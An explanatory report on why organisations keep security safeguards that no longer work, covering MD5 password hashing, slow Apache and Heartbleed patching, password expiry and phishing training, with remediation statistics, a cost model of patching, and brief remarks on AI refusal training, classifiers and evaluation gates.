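# Why organisations keep safeguards that no longer work, and what this means for AI developers

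## What counts as a safeguard that has stopped working

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Passwords, security updates and fraud checks are safeguards in ordinary computing, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have added their own, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Safeguards become outdated as attackers find ways round them, new research undercuts the findings that justified them, and better designs appear, yet organisations often keep the old measures running for years. Most measurements of this habit come from computer security, where researchers can scan the internet and count the systems that have been repaired.

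The MD5 hash function is an example of a safeguard that has stopped working. A website uses a hash function to turn each password into a fixed-length string, called a hash, which it stores instead of the password. At each login, it repeats the computation and checks whether the strings match. A thief who copies the database gets the hashes and still has to guess the passwords.

On the last day of 2008 a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws published CERT/CC's *MD5 vulnerable to collision attacks* (2008), which advised developers to avoid MD5 in any capacity and described it as "cryptographically broken and unsuitable for further use". Around 30% of the password datasets breached in 2021 and 2022 still used it, according to figures from the breach-tracking site Have I Been Pwned that appear in Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*.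 (Breached sites may well have had worse security than the rest, so this is not the share of all websites.)

Whether MD5 is broken depends on what it is used for, though. The attacks behind the 2008 notice produced collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same hash, and researchers used them to forge the certificates by which websites prove their identity to browsers. A collision does not recover anyone's password. MD5 fails at password storage mainly because it is fast. In tests for Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* (2026), one graphics card could try 220 billion MD5 hashes a second, enough to crack 60% of a collection of 231 million leaked passwords within an hour. *MD5 and HMAC-MD5 Security Considerations* (Turner and Chen, 2011), an internet standards document, advised only against using MD5 where collisions matter. Kamp (2012), who wrote md5crypt, a password scheme built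 on MD5, warned about passwords specifically in *CVE-2012-3287*, saying he no longer considered md5crypt safe and asking users to find something better. A site that lost MD5 password hashes in 2021 was therefore still using them thirteen years after the 2008 notice and nine years after Kamp's warning.

### Four situations that look alike

In the most familiar case, an organisation has not applied a fix that exists. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read the memory of web servers, including passwords and keys. The OpenSSL project released a corrected version on 7 April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports scans showing that 3% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months later. Most research on slow repair, including the work on outdated Apache web servers, concerns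 flaws like this in software that is otherwise worth keeping, rather than protections known to be useless. MD5 password storage is closer to a useless protection, but it also has a fix that a site owner can apply alone.

MD5 certificates were harder to get rid of, since the replacement worked only if others switched too. A site owner could get a certificate signed with a stronger algorithm and still be exposed, because an attacker with a forged certificate could impersonate the site to any visitor whose browser accepted MD5 signatures. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution at the time. Payment cards have the same problem, as a chip gives no protection in a shop that reads only the magnetic stripe.

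Sometimes a safeguard has nothing to patch, but the evidence no longer supports using it. Many companies still make staff change their passwords on a schedule, years after the German and US authorities that once recommended this withdrew the advice. Remediation means repairing, replacing or retiring a faulty safeguard or system, and in such cases it mostly means retiring a rule.

Finally, a test can keep running after its results have stopped being useful. An entrance exam on which every applicant scores 98% no longer helps to choose between them, even though it still takes place each year. This happened on a small scale in the Heartbleed research, where the team's scanner recorded servers as safe by default, so a check that timed out produced the same "safe" result as a check that succeeded. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that this gave a false negative rate of 6.5% to 10.5%. They noticed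 the problem by comparing repeated scans, since nobody reading a single scan could tell whether a "safe" result came from a check that had succeeded or one that had timed out.

### Measuring persistence

Suppose an organisation learns of 100 faults on the same day and watches them for a year.

| Day | Repaired that day | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 30 | 70 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 |
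| 200 | 15 | 15 |
| 365 (count ends) | 0 | 15 |

Plotting the last column against time gives a survival curve, which shows the share of faults remaining at each date. The half-life is the time it takes for half the faults to disappear, which is 30 days here.

The average repair time would mislead, because it leaves out the 15 faults that nobody has repaired. The 85 repaired faults took 58 days on average. If staff repair the other 15 on day 1,000, the average for all 100 rises to about 200 days, while the half-life stays at 30. Statisticians call the open faults right-censored, meaning that observation ended before they were repaired. Published figures often have this problem. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of how long software flaws wait for a patch, warns that the apparent improvement in its data since 2022 may be an artefact, because recent flaws have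 had less time to show long waits and unpatched ones are not measured.

Researchers deal with censoring by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each repair date it takes the faults still under observation, works out the fraction that survives, and multiplies these fractions together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where d is the number repaired on a date and n the number open and under observation just before it. Say that 10 of the 70 faults left after day 5 drop out of view, perhaps because the machines went offline. The 20 repairs on day 30 then come out of 60, and the estimate is 0.70 × (1 − 20/60), or about 47%. Treating the ten missing faults as unrepaired would have given 50%, and treating them as repaired 40%.

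The term "half-life" comes from radioactive decay, but organisations don't fix software flaws at the steady rate it implies. In the data behind Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, a summary of several years of research on software repair, organisations closed half of all flaws in the first month. If the number of open flaws had kept halving every month, about 0.02% would have remained after a year, but 16% did. The half-life evidently varies by system. It was 36 days for flaws on Microsoft systems and 369 days for those on network devices, and versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported were among the slowest to be fixed. An old system that is costly to change can therefore have flaws that stay open for years while the overall half-life looks respectable. The flaws that stay open longest matter more than the median for explaining why safeguards outlive their usefulness.

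### When the clock starts

Remediation lag is the time between learning of a fault and fixing it, so its length depends on whose knowledge we count from. Heartbleed has unusually complete dates. A Google employee found the bug on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April, and the fix and the public announcement both came on 7 April.

| Clock starts at | Date | Days to OpenSSL's fix | Days for a site that patched on 9 April |
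|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 21 March | 17 | 19 |
| Private report | 1 April | 6 | 8 |
| Public disclosure | 7 April | 0 | 2 |
| Availability of a fix | 7 April | 0 | 2 |

The site in the last column looks slow if we count from the bug's discovery, but prompt if we count from 7 April, the earliest its owner could have heard of the bug. Counting from discovery is right for measuring how long users were exposed to a flaw that somebody knew about, but it is unfair to the owner when judging their response. In many other cases disclosure comes before the fix, so counting from disclosure and counting from the fix also give different delays.

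Whether repairs appear to be slowing can depend on how the delay is measured. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion repair records from customers of Qualys, a company that sells software for managing security flaws. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited by attackers, up from 27% a year earlier. The median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days. Both can be true because the measures start at different events, and the median includes only instances that have been closed. Organisations had also closed 12% of the instances before CISA listed the flaws, which gives a negative delay when measured from the listing date.

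Often the dates are not public. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, looked for them in open records of 3,758 exploited flaws. They found a disclosure date for 98% and a patch date for 15.7%, but no date for the private report to the vendor for any of them. They also found that 40% of the "exploitation" dates in their first measurement were actually the dates when someone published attack code. For flaws patched after exploitation, relabelling those dates cut the median gap from 39.5 days to 10.6.

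When the evidence for a safeguard is withdrawn or a test becomes uninformative, there is no patch release date from which to measure how long an organisation takes to respond. A researcher has to choose a starting date, such as a change in official guidance, and defend the choice.

### Three safeguards in AI development

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write many things that would help someone do harm. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, describes the line that refusal training draws as brittle and binary, and proposes judging the safety of the answer instead of the intent of the request.

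A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that saves computing by running its more compute-intensive classifier only on content that an earlier check has flagged.

An evaluation gate is a test whose result decides whether a developer may train a model further or release it, or must first add stronger safeguards. Developers set out these gates in a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's capabilities to tests and safeguards. A test is saturated when leading models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or show that risk is low.

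Unlike in the software cases, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the refusal training or the classifier for every user at once. This mostly removes the wait for thousands of separate operators to install a fix, except for models that users download and run themselves. The delay between a private report and a fix remains, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no dates for that period in ordinary software.

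### Telling incentives from ignorance

An organisation may keep a faulty safeguard because nobody there knows of the fault, because the safeguard still does some good, because the organisation lacks the means to change it, or because the people who decide are better off leaving it alone. A long delay in changing the safeguard does not establish that incentives are the cause, though outsiders tend to assume they are.

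MD5 shows why. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which over 20% of freelance developers, asked to build password storage, chose MD5, and a later one in which only 36% of code reviewers pointed out insecure storage. Another team examined content management systems, the programs that many websites run on, in 2018 and found that around 27% used MD5 by default. Ignorance and inherited defaults could account for much of that 30% without anyone having weighed the trade-offs. MD5 still gives some protection, since 23% of the passwords in the Kaspersky test would take more than a year to crack, whereas plain-text storage exposes them all at once. But it should be compared with a modern replacement, and even allowing for the effort of switching, MD5 has little to recommend it.

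The direct way to test for ignorance is to tell people about a problem and see whether they fix it. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found 4,594 owners of German websites who used Google's visitor-tracking service without switching on a legally required privacy setting. The researchers wrote to a randomly chosen majority of them and left the rest as a control group. After two months and a reminder, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the problem, against 9.2% of the controls. The safeguard in this study had been left switched off and had not stopped working, but the result is still strong evidence that ignorance matters.

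The fact that 43% of owners did nothing after a warning is only weak evidence that they knew about the problem and did not care. Some letters surely went unread, and the researchers had picked this setting partly because owners had no reason to leave it off. Acting on a warning also does not clearly show that someone had been unaware of the problem. Notified operators in the Heartbleed study patched 47% more than those not yet contacted, but, as Maass and colleagues point out, all 17 who answered the team's questions had already known about the bug. The sample is small, but it suggests that a letter can also work by making a known problem a higher priority.

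An organisation may also keep something old because it lacks the means to change it or because it is still useful, and both explanations need ruling out. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), another notification experiment, notes that operators may hesitate to leave old, insecure software because newer versions would break other programs. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of reasons for and against updating, cites the official inquiry into the WannaCry attack on Britain's health service. The inquiry found that organisations could have prevented the attack or reduced its impact by taking basic steps, such as patching as the service's own technology body had directed. But they may not have had the staff to do so, or machines that could take the update.

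Positive evidence for incentives is behaviour that varies with who bears the consequences, while knowledge and danger stay roughly the same. In the German experiment, 69.6% of owners whose letter or email mentioned only privacy had still not acted before the reminder, compared with 50.1% of those warned of fines. Everyone had heard about the fault, so the gap came from what owners thought it might cost them, though the warning may simply have informed them of a law that applied to all of them. Florencio and Herley's *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* compared the password rules of 75 websites. Strictness showed no correlation with a site's size, the value of what it protected or how often it was attacked. Rules were less strict where sites sold advertising or had to compete for users, and Florencio and Herley concluded that the strictest sites were simply better insulated from the consequences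 of annoying their users. This is a correlation across sites that differ in many ways, and the evidence would be stronger if the same site had changed its rules when its exposure to those consequences changed.

The most convincing case would combine a dated record that the decision-makers knew of the fault, a replacement they could have used, and a change of course only when they had to pay for the failures themselves. For an AI developer, the record might be an internal test report or a message from an outside researcher. A liability shift is a rule change that moves the cost of a failure to the party that did not upgrade. It can prompt that change of course, which is why payment cards are worth studying.

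## Web servers left with known security holes

Incentives can explain a slow repair only if the people responsible know about the fault and have a fix they could use. Websites that run on Apache nearly meet both conditions. Apache is a free program that sends a site's pages to visitors, and the foundation that maintains it publishes the security flaws it learns of, usually with a new version that removes them. An organisation that stays on the old version has a known vulnerability, meaning a publicly recorded flaw that an attacker could use. As with Heartbleed, the organisation has failed to install a fix rather than kept a useless protection.

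*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) tracked the servers of more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations between 2000 and 2018. A web server normally sends its name and version number with each page, and the Internet Archive, which saves copies of websites, keeps those details with each copy. Suppose Apache releases a fix as version 2.2.3 in July. If the archive has a site on version 2.2.2 in July and on 2.2.3 in November, the site took at most four months to install the fix.

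Over those years people found 158 flaws in Apache, 28 of them severe, and the foundation released 115 updates that fixed them. "Severe" means a high score from the US standards agency NIST, and most severe flaws let an attacker break in over the network with little or no need to log in. The updates were all free, so price cannot explain why anyone delayed installing them.

The size of the problem depends a little on whose knowledge starts the clock:

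| Clock starts when | Organisations exposed to a severe flaw |
|---|---|
| Somebody reports the flaw to Apache | 68% |
| Apache makes the flaw public | nearly 60% |
| Apache releases a fixed version | 57% |

The top and bottom figures are averages across months from *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary by NBER, the US economics institute that published the paper. The middle figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023). Apache's developers evidently account for little of the exposure, since most of it remained after they had released fixes. The 2023 version also found that nearly 76% of firms waited at least six months after an update's release to install it, even though it fixed a severe flaw.

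These figures may be too high, because version numbers are an imperfect guide to whether a server is vulnerable. Companies that package Apache for business customers often copy a security fix into an old version and leave its number unchanged. Red Hat has a help page, *httpd fails our security scan*, for customers who want to know why it keeps an old Apache version when their scanner recommends an upgrade. Anyone who goes by the number alone will count these repaired servers as vulnerable. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein also explain, in an April 2024 draft of *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, that they could use only servers that gave their full version number. Administrators who hide it may well be more careful than the rest.

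### Which organisations fell behind

A chart in NBER's summary shows approximately how much more or less likely various organisations were to have a severe flaw they could have fixed.

| Characteristic | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hosts its site with a cloud company | −11 |
| Has only just started using Apache | −5 |
| Has a high-traffic website | +5 |
| Works in finance | +3 |
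| Works in healthcare | −2 |
| Works in government | −0.5 |

Cloud hosting stands out, with a gap of up to 20 points in some estimates. Cloud companies usually help with updates, which makes them easier. New users can also install the latest version without worrying about what it will break. Factors that should make security more valuable had weaker effects or the opposite of the expected effect. Busy sites were more often vulnerable, and the April 2024 draft has a similar but less certain result for sites that earn revenue from sales or advertising. NBER reports no consistent relationship for the three sectors that hold sensitive data, or for organisations in a state or industry that had recently suffered a data breach.

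All of these are correlations, and firms that move to the cloud may be better run in other ways. The evidence on updates themselves is stronger, because an ordinary firm has no say in when somebody discovers a flaw in Apache or what else goes into the new version. The researchers compared each firm with itself over time, using a model of the hazard, which is the chance that a firm still on the old version will update in a given month:

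hᵢ(t) = h₀ᵢ(t) × exp(b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …)

Here h₀ᵢ(t) is firm i's own usual rate of updating t months after a release, and the X terms describe the release, such as how many severe flaws it fixes. Each firm needs its own rate because firms that are always slow tend to run old versions with many severe flaws, so a model with one rate for all firms could make severe flaws appear to cause delay.

With that problem resolved, firms updated faster when a release fixed more severe flaws. They were slower when it also contained minor fixes or new features, and they preferred small updates to major new versions. So firms do respond to danger and effort. But most of the variation was between firms, with some updating promptly year after year while others let flaws pile up. Industry, location and the other factors the researchers could measure explained little of this variation.

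Cyentia found a similar spread in industry data. Its half-lives were about ten times as long for network devices as for Microsoft systems. They come from a research series with Kenna Security, a security company now part of Cisco, and the charts are several years old. Some organisations patched very fast and others very slowly, and size made little difference. Flaws with the top severity score were among the slowest to be fixed. Large organisations fixed flaws much faster when attack code existed, so they seem to have paid more attention to signs of a real attack than to the score.

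More recent figures show no sign of improvement. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's latest annual report on breaches. (Abbasi's steady 9-day median covers only closed instances.) Verizon's analysts blame the growing number of flaws, which they expect AI tools for finding flaws to increase further.

Automatic updates show how much the effort of patching matters. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, tracked 1,593 flaws in ten common desktop programs, such as browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers. The median time for a patch to reach half the vulnerable machines was 45 days. Only Chrome, which updated itself in every version studied, reached 90% of vulnerable machines for more than nine in ten groups of flaws. Knowledge also mattered, since patches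 reached half of the vulnerable machines belonging to security analysts in 18 days.

### Inside a slow patching process

Internet scans can show that a server is out of date but not what its owners were doing about it. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examined that work at a health agency of an Australian state government and the US multinational it paid to patch the operating systems of its 1,500 servers. Staff from both met every two weeks and logged their tasks in a shared spreadsheet. The agency expected them to install a patch within four weeks of its release, or within 48 hours if the risk was high.

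The researchers examined 232 closed tasks from October 2016 to May 2021. Of these, 132 had run late and 57 had not. The researchers excluded the other 43 for reasons such as a missing end date. They timed each task from when somebody entered it in the log. The people who had to act therefore already had the task in front of them, so ignorance of the fault cannot be the main reason for the delays.

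One task from June 2018 was to replace outdated versions of Internet Explorer on some of the servers. The plan allowed a week for this. In September a quote for the work was waiting for a team's approval, and in October someone still had to confirm that the approval had come through. The task closed in May 2019, almost eleven months after it began.

Dissanayake and colleagues counted 417 mentions of nine causes across the 132 late tasks, or about three for each.

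| Cause of delay | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination between teams, customers and suppliers | 24.9% |
| Late reports, server details and other inputs | 16.8% |
| Complicated or faulty patches | 13.7% |
| Work that needed human expertise | 13.4% |
| Too few staff, too little time or equipment | 9.6% |
| Approvals, schedules and holidays | 7.4% |
| Services that could not go offline | 6.0% |
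| Limits of the patching tools | 4.6% |
| Poor planning and execution (the remainder) | 3.6% |

Most late tasks had several causes, so better coordination would not necessarily remove a quarter of the delays. The researchers did not count how often the same problems occurred in the 57 tasks that finished on time, so we can't tell which problems set late tasks apart. They also had to leave out 36 tasks that were still open, which may include the slowest. The study covers only one agency and its contractor, in a field where downtime is unusually dangerous.

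Still, some delays in the study had little to do with anyone deciding against a patch. Over half of all delays arose during installation, when a server usually has to restart. Even with approval, staff would phone the ambulance service before patching its system, in case they shut it down in the middle of an operation. Legacy systems (old ones that are costly to change or no longer supported) sometimes delayed patching for months because critical medical services depended on them.

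Incentives may be behind some of the cases in these categories, though. In May 2019 the staff wanted to move one server's patching to a different time of day because a backup kept interfering. Five weeks later the log still showed no response from the business side. That counts as poor coordination, but a department that suffers from the downtime and would not pay for a breach also has little reason to answer. People are unlikely to admit this in the minutes of a meeting between a customer and its contractor.

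### When a patch is worth its cost

Economists usually model patching as a comparison of two costs. Let c be what it costs a firm to install the patch, including staff time and downtime. Let p be the chance over the next year that attackers break in through the hole if it stays open, and L the firm's own loss if they do. The firm patches if

c < pL

Suppose a patch costs a firm $20,000 (c), and leaving the hole open carries a 0.5% chance (p) of a breach that would cost the firm $2 million (L). The firm's expected loss is 0.005 × $2,000,000 = $10,000, so it is better off leaving the hole open. If a breach would also do $3 million of harm to the firm's customers, the expected loss to everyone is 0.005 × $5,000,000 = $25,000, which is more than the patch costs. Patching would then be better for society as a whole, but a firm that considers only its own losses would not patch, even if it knew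 all these numbers.

When a company leaves a security hole open, other people can be harmed. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues recount that in the 2017 Equifax breach, attackers exposed the private information of over 143 million people through a flaw in the company's web software, two months after a patch became available. An AI developer could bear an even smaller share of the harm, since the victims of a misused model may be neither the developer nor its customers.

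A penalty can close the gap. If a firm that leaves the hole open has to pay F with probability q, it patches when

c < pL + qF

In the example, qF has to exceed $20,000 − $10,000 = $10,000, so the less often firms get caught, the larger the fine has to be.

| When the firm has to pay | q | F must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a breach | 0.5% | $2 million |
| When inspectors catch 1 in 20 unpatched firms | 5% | $200,000 |
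| When regular scans catch half of them | 50% | $20,000 |

A penalty that applies only after a breach has to be very large, and a small firm may go bankrupt before paying it.

An expected penalty (qF) just above $10,000 would be enough to make this firm patch, but a better general rule is to set qF equal to the expected harm to customers, here 0.005 × $3,000,000 = $15,000. The firm's calculation then matches society's whatever the patch costs, because the firm will pay up to $25,000, which is what avoiding the breach is worth to everyone combined. If qF were raised to $25,000, the firm would pay up to $35,000, which is more than avoiding the breach is worth.

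Making the patch cheaper also works. If its cost, c, falls below $10,000, the firm will install it without any penalty. Moving a site to the cloud may work partly by lowering c.

The model can also explain why a firm delays a patch rather than refusing it. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, waiting a month costs the firm about $830. That may be less than it saves by waiting for the next planned restart, or by letting other firms find out whether the patch is faulty. But the risk is rarely so even, because each month of waiting is likely to cost more once attack code is out. Nappa and colleagues found that typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable machines had the patch by then.

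### Why firms with more to lose did not patch more

A simple reading of the model predicts that a firm with a larger L will patch more, and the Apache data don't show this. But high traffic is a poor test because it raises both the loss from a breach, L, and the cost of patching, c. Suppose a busy site would lose $4 million in a breach, twice as much as the firm above, so that pL is $20,000. If it has to patch at night and run a backup server, c might rise to $30,000, which is still more than pL, so the site won't patch.

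Sectors with sensitive data may be a weaker test of the model than they seem, because a leak of medical records mainly harms patients. Working in healthcare may raise the harm to others much more than the hospital's own loss, in which case the model would not predict faster patching. The lack of response to nearby breaches is harder for the model to explain. News of an attack on a similar firm should make managers think their own risk is higher, without raising the cost of each patch. However, they may reasonably think that a password stolen from another firm is no evidence about the security of their own version of Apache.

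The lasting differences between firms are the hardest finding to explain with the model. Two firms that look alike in size, industry and website can behave differently for years. The model would fit almost any behaviour if we explained slower updating by higher costs that nobody has measured, such as those of a badly organised IT department. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues suggest that a firm first settles on a routine, such as updating at once, after a wait or never, and only then decides about timing. If that is right, few firms compare c with pL each time a patch comes out. The model would describe only how a firm adjusts around its routine, where it fits the evidence well. A penalty would have to be large or visible enough to make someone reconsider the routine.

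Firms that did not patch have two good replies. One is that many listed flaws can't be exploited in their set-up. BSA's *An Opportunity to Improve Cybersecurity* makes this point on behalf of software companies, which have an interest in it, but it is true. For example, one flaw listed in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, affects Apache 2.4.66 and earlier. It lets an attacker crash a process only where the server works as a caching forward proxy, which fetches and stores pages from other sites for its users. A company that uses Apache just to publish its own website faces no risk from this flaw, even if it runs an affected version.

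Their other reply is that patches can do damage. Dissanayake and colleagues describe hospital staff complaining that their printers stopped working after a round of patching that nobody had checked properly. A 1% chance of an outage costing $500,000 adds $5,000 to c, and the figure could be far higher for a busy site or an ambulance service. This risk is a reason to test patches and install them in stages, and it can justify a delay of days or weeks. A six-month delay in patching a severe flaw is much harder to justify, unless the firm cannot test patches at all.

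The argument about set-ups is also weaker for flaws that attackers are already using. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports an analysis by the cyber-risk company KYND of more than 2,000 organisations, including FTSE 350 and S&P 500 companies. Only 11% were exposed to such flaws, far below the 57% for severe flaws in Apache, although the samples and years differ. Of those, 88% had been exposed for at least six months, even though fixes were available. A count at one moment catches more long exposures than short ones, so this does not mean that 88% of such flaws stay open that long. A firm that had examined its set-up and found a flaw harmless would have a sound reason to leave it, but neither version numbers nor outside scans can show how many firms had done so.

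If effort affects patching more than fear does, software makers can help by making patches easier to install. NBER's summary suggests that firms may be quicker to install a fix for a severe flaw if it is released separately from new features. It adds that forcing software makers to disclose every flaw quickly may help attackers more than users while so many users are slow to patch.

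## Password expiry and phishing training

The organisations that ran old versions of Apache left a known hole open when they could have installed a fix. Password expiry and phishing training are a different problem, because they are safeguards that protect much less than people once thought. The case for password expiry, which makes staff choose a new password at set intervals such as every 90 days, has failed, so companies that still have this rule should retire it. The case for phishing training, which teaches staff to spot emails that trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords, looks weak too. A large trial found that it helped hospital staff only a little.

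### Why the case for expiry failed

Gerlitz and colleagues give two reasons why security experts used to recommend regular password changes. Passwords on a stolen list would often be out of date by the time an attacker got it, and an attacker who guessed passwords by computer would run out of time. Ninety days seemed short enough to defeat guessing and long enough for staff to tolerate.

The guessing argument is weak even for people who pick completely random passwords. Suppose an attacker needs a year to try every possible password. One that never changes is certain to fall within the year. If it changes every quarter, the attacker gets through a quarter of the possibilities each time, and the chance of success over the year is

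1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ ≈ 68%

If a slower attacker needs ten years to try every possible password, changing the password every quarter cuts the chance of a correct guess in the first year from 10% to 9.6%. Adding one random letter would help far more, because the search would then take at least 26 times as long.

When a password expires, most people change it slightly, for example by raising the number at the end, rather than picking a random new one. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 experiment with a program that worked out people's new passwords from their old ones. The program found 41% of them when it could test its guesses offline and 17% when it had to guess online. Expiry also does little against a thief who moves quickly. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a security company's finding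 that attackers used half of a set of stolen logins within twelve hours.

Expiry still gives some protection. An attacker who tries an old leaked password unchanged will fail, which helps if an employee used the same password at work and on a shopping site that was later hacked. It is also unclear whether expiry makes people choose weaker passwords. NIST, the US standards body, argues that it does, but a 2018 survey found that the new passwords were usually about as secure. The better objection is that the small benefit does not justify the trouble, since a company can look for signs that someone has stolen a password and force a change only then.

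Both national authorities eventually adopted this view. NIST dropped its recommendation in a 2016 draft and made the change final in June 2017, when its *Special Publication 800-63B* said that organisations "should not" require periodic changes. The wording became stricter in July 2025, when *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) replaced that document. Its chapter on passwords, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, states that organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically" but must force a change if there is evidence that the password has been compromised. NIST's guidelines are voluntary for private companies.

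In 2019, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) still recommended changing passwords "at appropriate intervals". At the start of 2020, it told companies to avoid changing passwords only because time had passed, and to detect stolen passwords instead. It said companies that cannot set up such detection should still consider regular changes.

### How quickly German companies dropped the rule

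Gerlitz and colleagues compared four surveys of German companies, one from just before the BSI's change and three from after it. In each survey, the people responsible for logins described their company's password policy in their own words.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the sample | 54 | 52 | 63 | 80 |
| Mentioned password expiry | 72.2% | 51.9% | 34.9% | 35.0% |
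| Required a change every 90 days | 33.3% | 23.1% | 12.7% | 6.2% |
| Said they had no expiry | 1.9% | 9.6% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Required two-factor login | 22.2% | 32.7% | 55.6% | 51.2% |

In 2023 the researchers also asked directly whether staff had to change their passwords on a schedule, and 45% of companies required it. Some respondents had evidently left out the rule when describing their policy. The 45% figure is therefore the better estimate of how many companies still had the rule, but 35% is the right figure to compare with 72.2% because the earlier surveys did not include the direct question.

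In these surveys, the share of companies with password expiry took about two years to halve after the BSI's announcement in early 2020. That is slow compared with most software patches, but many companies did drop the rule. The share did not fall further in the third year. This could be chance, since the samples are small and consist of different companies each time, or the companies that found it easy to drop the rule may already have done so.

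Respondents came from the BSI's own newsletter, so they were more likely than most to have heard about the change. The surveys therefore probably overstate how quickly German companies in general dropped expiry. Gerlitz and colleagues, however, call the direction of the bias unclear, because people who care about security may also keep every measure that might help. It is also hard to know how many companies outside the sample use expiry at all, because a small firm with little interest in security may never have introduced it.

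Some organisations kept password expiry because they did not know about the BSI's change. Eight months after it, 25% of respondents had not heard of it, although they subscribed to the BSI's newsletter. Neglect explains less than one might expect, because many companies revised their password policy and still kept expiry. In 2023, 34 companies that had revised their policy since the BSI's change said whether they had expiry, and 19 still did.

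The BSI's exception also makes the 45% look worse than it is. Of the 33 companies with expiry that answered a question about detecting stolen passwords, 20 had no technical checks, so some of them may have been following the BSI's advice for companies that can't run such checks. Respondents without checks cited a lack of time, money and staff, organisational obstacles or technical difficulties, and Gerlitz and colleagues found the BSI's guidance on how to set up the checks very vague. Dropping the expiry rule takes almost no work, but the BSI also wants companies to put something in its place, which takes more.

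### Auditors, customers and old rules

In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their company still had expiry. A few gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| To increase security | 17 |
| Official or industry requirements | 5 |
| Left over from the past | 5 |
| The chief executive or internal policy | 4 |
| No alternative in place | 4 |
| Customers or their contracts | 3 |
| Seen as best practice | 2 |
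| Already being changed | 1 |

Half of those who mentioned security were vague, saying for instance that expiry gives "some security". Others gave a specific purpose, such as getting rid of passwords stored with an old hash function. These answers are self-reports, and people who were mainly worried about being blamed for a breach would also say "security".

About a third of respondents said someone else required password expiry. One chief executive insisted on it against the advice of the company's security department. Another respondent handled classified data under official rules they considered outdated, and others mentioned the payment-card industry's security standard. The company that was already changing its policy still had to convince an auditor.

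Advice that an authority has withdrawn can therefore remain in other people's documents. If the BSI rewrites its guidance, that does not change a customer's contract, a card-industry standard or an auditor's checklist. Password expiry is more like the MD5 certificates than the Apache servers, because a company that wants to drop it may have to wait for others to change first.

Security professionals may not know that the guidance has changed. In a public comment on NIST's draft, *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry. This is one person's experience, but he was writing seven years after NIST had advised against the practice.

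Apthorpe and colleagues found a similar pattern in the published policies of 135 US and Canadian colleges. 27% of the colleges required regular password changes for everyone, and another 10% required them for some users. These figures may be underestimates, since many colleges published nothing on the subject. One college had clearly heard about the new advice, because its question-and-answer page addressed why it was introducing regular changes when they were no longer best practice. The college answered that they limit how long an attacker can use a stolen account, and that it had settled on an interval somewhere between 90 days and never.

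The same colleges had been much better at following advice to add safeguards. NIST had also strengthened its recommendation of multi-factor login, where users give a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and 70% of the colleges required it for everyone. But 46% still required certain types of character in passwords and 26% still used security questions, although NIST had advised them to drop both. New safeguards seem to spread more easily than old ones disappear. However, adding multi-factor login also improves security more than dropping a password rule does, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The German surveys show the opposite pattern, with password expiry falling by 37 percentage points between 2019 and 2023 while required two-factor login rose by 29.

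### What phishing training achieved in a hospital

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent more than 19,500 employees a fake phishing email each month, using ten different emails. Employees who clicked the link were counted as having failed.

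The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups of about 3,950. Control group members who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked immediately got a lesson. The lesson was either a page to read or a set of questions, and it was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

Trained staff had a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower on average, and their odds of failing were 9.5% lower. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of email affected the failure rate far more, as these five examples show.

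| Subject of the fake email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolling for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
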